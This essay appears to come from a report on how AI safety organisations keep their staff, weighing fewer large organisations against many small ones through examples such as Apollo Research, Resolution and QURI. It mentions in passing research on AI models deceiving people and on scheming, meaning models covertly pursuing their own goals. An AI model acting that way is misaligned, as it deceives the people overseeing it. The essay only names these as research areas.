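The score depends on more than originality. A long reference list tends to lower a paper's score, because later papers have more chances to cite one of its references. Researchers may also choose team size to suit the project, writing up a strange new idea with one friend but gathering ten people for a large experiment. Splitting a team halfway through a large experiment wouldn't give its members a more original idea to work on.

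The finding is also about how many people produce one piece of work together, not the size of their employer. Three researchers at Google DeepMind can write a paper as a small team, and a nonprofit with eight staff can join a project with forty authors. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether small organisations are better places for original research, or what happens when a whole field consists of them.

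Not every team exists to produce disruptive ideas. A new theory of how AI models come to deceive people might well come from two researchers who left a larger group to pursue it. But the evaluator's tests are useful mainly because it runs them the same way on each new model, which lets people compare this year's results with last year's. If Hanna and her four teammates had split into two groups with separate methods, each group might have had a more original idea, but nobody would have had a consistent set of results.

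## Fewer large organisations or many small ones

If the evaluator and a nearby policy group were two teams in one organisation, Hanna could move between them without resigning. Some people therefore argue for fewer, larger organisations, while others think the field needs many more small ones.

### The case for larger organisations

Ozzie Gooen founded QURI, a nonprofit that built software for estimation and forecasting. When it had two staff, he argued that effective altruism had split into too many tiny groups. Most of the money came from a few funders with similar views but went to many separate nonprofits, a combination he thought was unusual.

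In small organisations, staff who want to try another team, even for a few months, have to resign and then spend anything from two to more than six months applying for jobs. They may also worry that their colleagues will resent the move. Managers also find it hard to move people between teams. Gooen gave the example of Amazon, which built the first version of Prime in under two months, largely because Jeff Bezos could quickly put the right people on it, whereas nobody has the authority to borrow one person from each of six nonprofits. The nonprofits' directors can hardly move at all, because funders often trust them personally.

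Each group also has to build its own administration. Gooen spent months on tasks such as choosing accountants and setting up payments. Each group needs its own board too. The staff often choose its members, who are usually part-time and unpaid. Some people defend spin-outs by arguing that the field has too few managers to run new projects inside existing organisations. Gooen replied that a new nonprofit then needs a good board instead of a good manager, and has all the paperwork as well.

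A large organisation can close a project quickly and give its best people other work. A small nonprofit that loses its main grant tends to spend months applying for other funding, and may continue to exist for a while after most of its staff have gone.

The manager of another small organisation agreed with Gooen and added that small employers struggle to offer parental leave or stable contracts. The manager said that explaining the organisation's series of grants and runways to candidates was "a massive turn-off".

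### What small organisations do better

Founders and early staff may work much harder because the organisation feels like their own. Gooen accepted that he would be less motivated inside a mediocre organisation, but thought he could have run QURI happily inside a good one that left him some freedom. He had started the work at the Future of Humanity Institute and liked much about it, though Oxford was a poor fit for software projects.

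Small groups can also act faster, because fewer people have to approve a decision, and they have less reputation to protect. A former researcher at Rethink Priorities felt less free to publish rough or controversial work as that organisation grew. Every claim went through more checks, even in articles on topics the researcher considered unpromising. The researcher also found it hard to say publicly that wild animal welfare was a poor cause when colleagues were raising money for it. A researcher who values candour might leave a large employer for this reason.

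Legal trouble spreads more easily when projects share a legal entity. Gooen had heard that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX caused problems for every project under Effective Ventures, a charity that housed many effective altruism groups, even those with no link to FTX. He didn't conclude that Effective Ventures was too big, because it had perhaps 100 staff, compared with 1,155 at the American Civil Liberties Union. Separate subsidiaries can contain some of the risk, but they bring back some of the paperwork.

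Another objection is that large organisations weaken competition. If two nonprofits run one project each, a donor could rank the projects in two ways, and a gift to the first nonprofit rules out one of them. If each runs two projects, there are 24 possible rankings, and the gift rules out only the four in which both of the first nonprofit's projects come last. With five projects each, it rules out one ranking in 252. A weak project could therefore survive for years beside a good one. This matters less when a funder can question the director about each project before giving, as the largest AI safety funders can.

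Size also doesn't guarantee job security, because a manager at a large organisation can spend a team's money on something else. Two people at a nonprofit with a one-year grant and another six months of reserves know that no manager above them can do this.

Much of what Gooen blamed on size may come from how funders give money. If ten groups each get a grant to employ one researcher for six months, each will offer a six-month contract. One organisation with the same money could employ five people for a year and share out the work if somebody left. But the funders could also give the ten groups longer grants. A large organisation funded by short grants might be worse off than a small one, because it would have more people to pay and be no more certain of being able to pay them.

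Good mergers are also hard to find. One reader of Gooen's argument spent ten minutes going through a list of effective altruism organisations and struggled to think of any sensible mergers, though the list left out most of the small AI safety groups.

A compromise would be about 20 organisations with 50 staff each. The person who suggested this had effective altruism as a whole in mind, and thought a single organisation of 1,000 would probably be the worst option. In AI safety, the September 2025 list had about 115 organisations with 1,100 people, an average of just under ten each. Reaching 20 would require more than four in five of them to merge or close. With the evaluator's ratio of juniors to senior posts, a senior post would open roughly every 14 months at an organisation of 50, instead of every five years. The average junior's odds of getting one would be no better, though.

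### The case for more organisations

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, argued that AI safety needed more organisations because the existing ones were rejecting too many capable applicants, though he agreed that it is normally wiser to join an existing group and help it grow. He guessed, from Apollo's applicants and conversations with other employers, that there were between two and twenty times as many suitable people as places. The low figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring.

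Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if a new group failed. Its staff could take the experience they had gained to another group, and many of them would otherwise have had no job in the field. New groups could also produce supervisors, because people learn to mentor by doing it. He suggested a standard starting grant of $250,000 to $500,000 to fund five people for six months. He admitted that he was biased, having just started an organisation himself.

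Existing organisations could in principle have hired those applicants. Magdalena Wache once thought this would be better than starting new organisations, because existing ones already had managers and administration. After talking to a few people at AI safety organisations, Wache concluded that growth is harder than it looks. A larger group needs more management, so the overhead may not fall by much. A larger group also takes longer to change direction, and each team's reputation depends on what the others do. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they fit what employers told MATS about their shortage of supervisors.

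Hobbhahn was mainly concerned with people who couldn't get into the field, and Gooen with people who couldn't move once they were in it. Both can be right, since a hundred new groups of five would employ 500 more people, many of whom would outgrow their jobs within a few years.

The field has since grown much more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. He favoured a tenfold increase every two years, and thought a handful of existing organisations could manage that increase in about four years. The field grew by an estimated 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about seven years.

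### Growth, mergers and closures since 2023

Apollo Research began with eight researchers and engineers, under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. Its *18-month update* (2024) reports that it had hired five people in six months, all of them its first choices. But its runway averaged nine months, and its leaders spent so much time raising money that their technical work and management suffered. It wanted more funding partly to pay "less uncompetitive salaries" and keep staff.

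Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a stated public purpose. It expected the change to make growth easier, and raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI agents. One of its three board seats goes to a director who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Luthien, another AI safety organisation, is making the same change. Money from investors can free an organisation's head from grant deadlines, but staff who joined a nonprofit to do research may not want to work for a software business.

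By mid-2026 Apollo Research had about 35 people in London. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports another three in a new San Francisco office, which was due to grow to at least ten by the end of the year, and plans for an office in Washington. Apollo now has separate teams for research on scheming (AI models covertly pursuing their own goals), monitoring and governance, and can arrange transfers between offices, so its staff have choices they didn't have in 2023.

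Apollo grew but still lost one of its founders, Lee Sharkey. In 2024 he led a team there that was developing a new way to take apart a model's inner workings, and he hoped to expand it. According to his MATS profile, *Lee Sharkey*, he now leads a team at the company Goodfire that has worked on the same family of methods. The research seems to have continued, so the loss was probably greater for Apollo than for the field.

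Resolution is a more deliberate attempt to build a large organisation out of small teams. It brought together researchers from Timaeus, a small nonprofit, and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and it aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution argues that separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times if superintelligence is a few years away. Teams in one organisation can also share the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before they give outsiders access to their strongest models. To keep some of the advantages of small teams, Resolution gives its research directors wide freedom over what their divisions study and whom they hire.

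Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive called its $160 million commitment to Resolution the funder's biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs, according to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*. Resolution therefore has good reason to hire quickly, but it doesn't plan to take people who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that this may leave fewer opportunities for juniors, and that it may compete with other groups for scarce experienced researchers. If it hired 40 experienced researchers from groups of eight, its own retention could be excellent while juniors in those groups lost their mentors. Resolution says it will recommend smaller groups to funders and may later pass on some money itself.

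The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and EA Funds, which makes grants in several cause areas, were one project from 2017 to 2020, then separated. Both belonged to Effective Ventures. When Effective Ventures began to wind down, they decided to leave as a single organisation, with a target date of 1 July 2025. CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* acknowledges that many of the same people had to handle both the merger and the separation from Effective Ventures, and that the combined organisation planned to stop processing new grant recommendations for two months. An applicant close to running out of money could have lost staff in that time.

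Since the merger, EA Funds has been working towards a full-time leader for each fund, which should create some senior posts. It is also closing its Long-Term Future Fund. According to *Closing the LTFF*, that fund's managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money, and the rest will pay for the successor fund's first grants. Gooen was referring to this kind of closure when he said that large organisations can end one project and move its resources to another.

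Arkose, a small group that helped experienced professionals enter AI safety, held calls with 311 of them in about 18 months. It closed for lack of funding after applying to all the major funders of such work. It had little money left and little or no feedback from funders, and chose to close rather than redesign its work to suit them.

*QURI is moving into maintenance mode* explains that Gooen eventually took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, leaving his own small organisation, QURI, with no full-time staff. For the previous year QURI had mainly been him. He felt held back by a small computing budget and was increasingly concerned that powerful AI might arrive soon. Merging with another small nonprofit might have given him colleagues, but probably not much more computing power.

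Large employers break up teams too. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein shapes, after eight years. Some members left the company and others got new work inside it, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. A large employer can often save people's jobs by reassigning them, but it doesn't necessarily keep them working together.

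### Better jobs in the same organisation

An employer can create a senior research post that offers higher pay and control over one's own line of work, without management duties. If the evaluator's twelve staff cost $2.4 million a year, a $50,000 rise for one of them would add about 2%. Resolution's upper pay levels for engineers seem to work like this, though Resolution is too new for anyone to know whether they keep people.

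A senior research post without management duties helps researchers who would otherwise have no senior post to move into, and those who became managers only out of duty. But if all the best researchers choose such posts, juniors will have even fewer supervisors, so the employer might ask each senior researcher to mentor one person. The post also does little for operations associates, for whom the nearest equivalent may be full responsibility for a conference or a hiring round, with its own budget.

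Management training addresses poor supervision. Hobbhahn thought, from what he called very limited experience, that good management depends mostly on whether an organisation prioritises it. The skills can be ordinary. When an employee at CEA began to imagine disaster on a project she was leading, her manager brought their weekly meeting forward, went through each part of the work with her and agreed the next steps. By the end of the week she felt much better.

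If the evaluator's two managers each spent a day a month on training, it would take a little over one person-month a year. Each departure takes up eight person-months, so the training would save as much time as it uses if it prevented one resignation every seven years. That is a modest effect, but no trial in AI safety seems to show whether training achieves it. Training also can't give a director more time, so it should help more with vague goals than with a real shortage of supervisors.

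### Moving without starting again

Under a secondment, Hanna would work for another organisation for a few months with a guaranteed job to return to. This suits people who are curious about other work or tired of their own. Governments routinely lend officials to one another. Gooen wanted QURI's staff to be able to rotate in and out, but separate missions and grant agreements make secondments between nonprofits awkward, and they don't seem to have become common.

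If nobody covered for Hanna during her four months away, the evaluator would lose four person-months of work, half of what it would lose if she left. The secondment would therefore have to reduce her chance of leaving by 50 percentage points to be worthwhile for the evaluator. If the other organisation sent someone in exchange who worked at half her output, the loss would be two person-months and the threshold 25 points. The secondment is easier to justify from the field's point of view, because Hanna would be doing useful work while she was away. The evaluator also runs the risk that she likes the other job better.

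With an applicant's permission, shared hiring records would let an employer see how she did on another organisation's work test or how her last manager rated her. A strong employee could then change jobs in weeks, and generalists would gain most. Trusted referrals already provide some of this information, but mainly for people with good connections.

With shared records, one employer's mistake could hurt a candidate's chances with every other employer. Suppose a work test wrongly fails a good candidate 20% of the time. If five employers test her independently, the chance that all five reject her by mistake is about 0.03%. If all five use one shared result, the chance is 20%. Employers could avoid this by sharing only the results of people who passed. Shared records would probably improve retention across the field, but any one employer might lose staff faster because leaving would be easier.

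### Funding and administration

Multi-year grants reduce job insecurity, but when a funder renews them matters as well as how long they last. If a funder renews a two-year grant every year, with a year still left to run, staff always have at least twelve months of pay secured. If the funder loses confidence, staff have a year to finish their work and find other jobs. However, the funder may have to spend $2.4 million on the last year of an evaluator it no longer believes in. A reserve is a cheaper way to provide some of this security. Apollo aimed never to have less than six months of runway.

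FAR.AI used large commitments from several funders to plan a new governance division and fellowships for more than 20 people a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). These projects need leaders, so secure money can also create senior posts. No published figures compare resignations under long and short grants.

A faster funding decision can matter as much as a longer grant. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, ran out of money while waiting for an answer from the Long-Term Future Fund. By then, its founder had decided to stop running the project before it next needed funding, even if this application succeeded in full. *Shutting down AI Safety Support* mentions that a new organisation followed, Ashgro, which acts as a fiscal sponsor.

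A fiscal sponsor gives a director more time for staff by taking over much of the administration. Rethink Priorities sponsored Apollo and, from 2023, QURI. Gooen considered sponsorship a solid gain, though only part of what a large organisation provides. Sponsors usually charge a share of the project's income and expect it to raise its own money, so they don't make its funding last longer. They can also slow decisions and expose the project to other people's legal problems. In 2024 Apollo expected to gain autonomy and save money by leaving Rethink Priorities. Sponsorship may therefore be most useful in an organisation's first few years.

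### Mergers and planned spin-outs

A merger can give staff more projects to choose from and remove duplicated paperwork, but it can make promotion harder. For example, two evaluation organisations with twelve staff each might have four senior posts between them. After merging, they would need only one head of operations, leaving three senior posts and 21 juniors. With no growth, a junior's chance of promotion would fall from 2% a year to 1.4%. The other head of operations would lose their job or accept a more junior one. Companies often pay executives well to accept this, which nonprofits can't easily do.

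The Centre for Effective Altruism's merger doesn't seem to have held back its programmes. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that engagement grew by 20–25% in 2025, more than double the target, with no rise in spending. Engagement is weak evidence, though, of whether staff were happier or stayed longer.

Small groups can also share facilities while remaining separate employers. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* suggests that collaborations in AI safety could gradually grow into something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where many institutions use equipment that none could afford alone. Such a collaboration might have helped Gooen with computing power, but it would take a lot of coordination and government support.

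A planned spin-out suits someone whose project has outgrown the organisation or conflicts with its purpose. If Hanna still wanted to write proposals for regulators, the evaluator could let her and two colleagues try it for a year while it handled their payroll and administration, then help them become independent. Gooen recommended trying projects inside an existing organisation first, because if the idea fails, good people can return to other work there.

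Rethink Priorities has done something similar with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and the Centre for the Governance of AI shows that a team can outlast its parent organisation. However, the parent loses several people at once, and the new group needs a board, a funder and someone to run operations. These examples also make spin-outs look more successful than they are, because people mostly remember the ones that survived.

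### When to help someone leave

When an employee is ready for a job that her employer can't offer within a reasonable time but another organisation can, her employer should help her leave. The evaluator loses eight person-months of work by replacing Hanna. If she would get 50% more done elsewhere, the field makes up that loss in 16 months. If she would get only 10% more done, it takes almost seven years, and the director should try to improve her present job first.

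Some organisations exist partly to train people for other employers. GovAI describes developing talent as half of its mission, because government bodies and other key institutions are short of expertise. If one of its researchers takes a useful government post, the move serves that mission, even though it raises GovAI's attrition rate. GovAI still needs to keep enough experienced people to train the next group.

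An employer should also help someone leave when she has stopped believing in the work or has to move for family reasons. In the first case, a pay rise may keep her for another year without making her care about the project. But if she is leaving because of something the employer could fix, such as a careless manager or a salary well below what the budget allows, helping her go would leave the problem for her successor.

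The director can help in simple ways, by giving her an honest reference, an introduction to another director and time to finish a joint paper. He needn't recommend her for work that he believes is dangerous, but he shouldn't punish her for choosing it. He also shouldn't use the good of the field as an excuse to push out someone who wants to stay.

Directors who treat leavers well may also hear about departures earlier. If Hanna feels safe telling her director four months before she goes, the evaluator can have a successor ready on the day she leaves. That would avoid the four-month vacancy, which accounts for half the cost of replacing her, and Hanna could teach the new engineer how the test software works.
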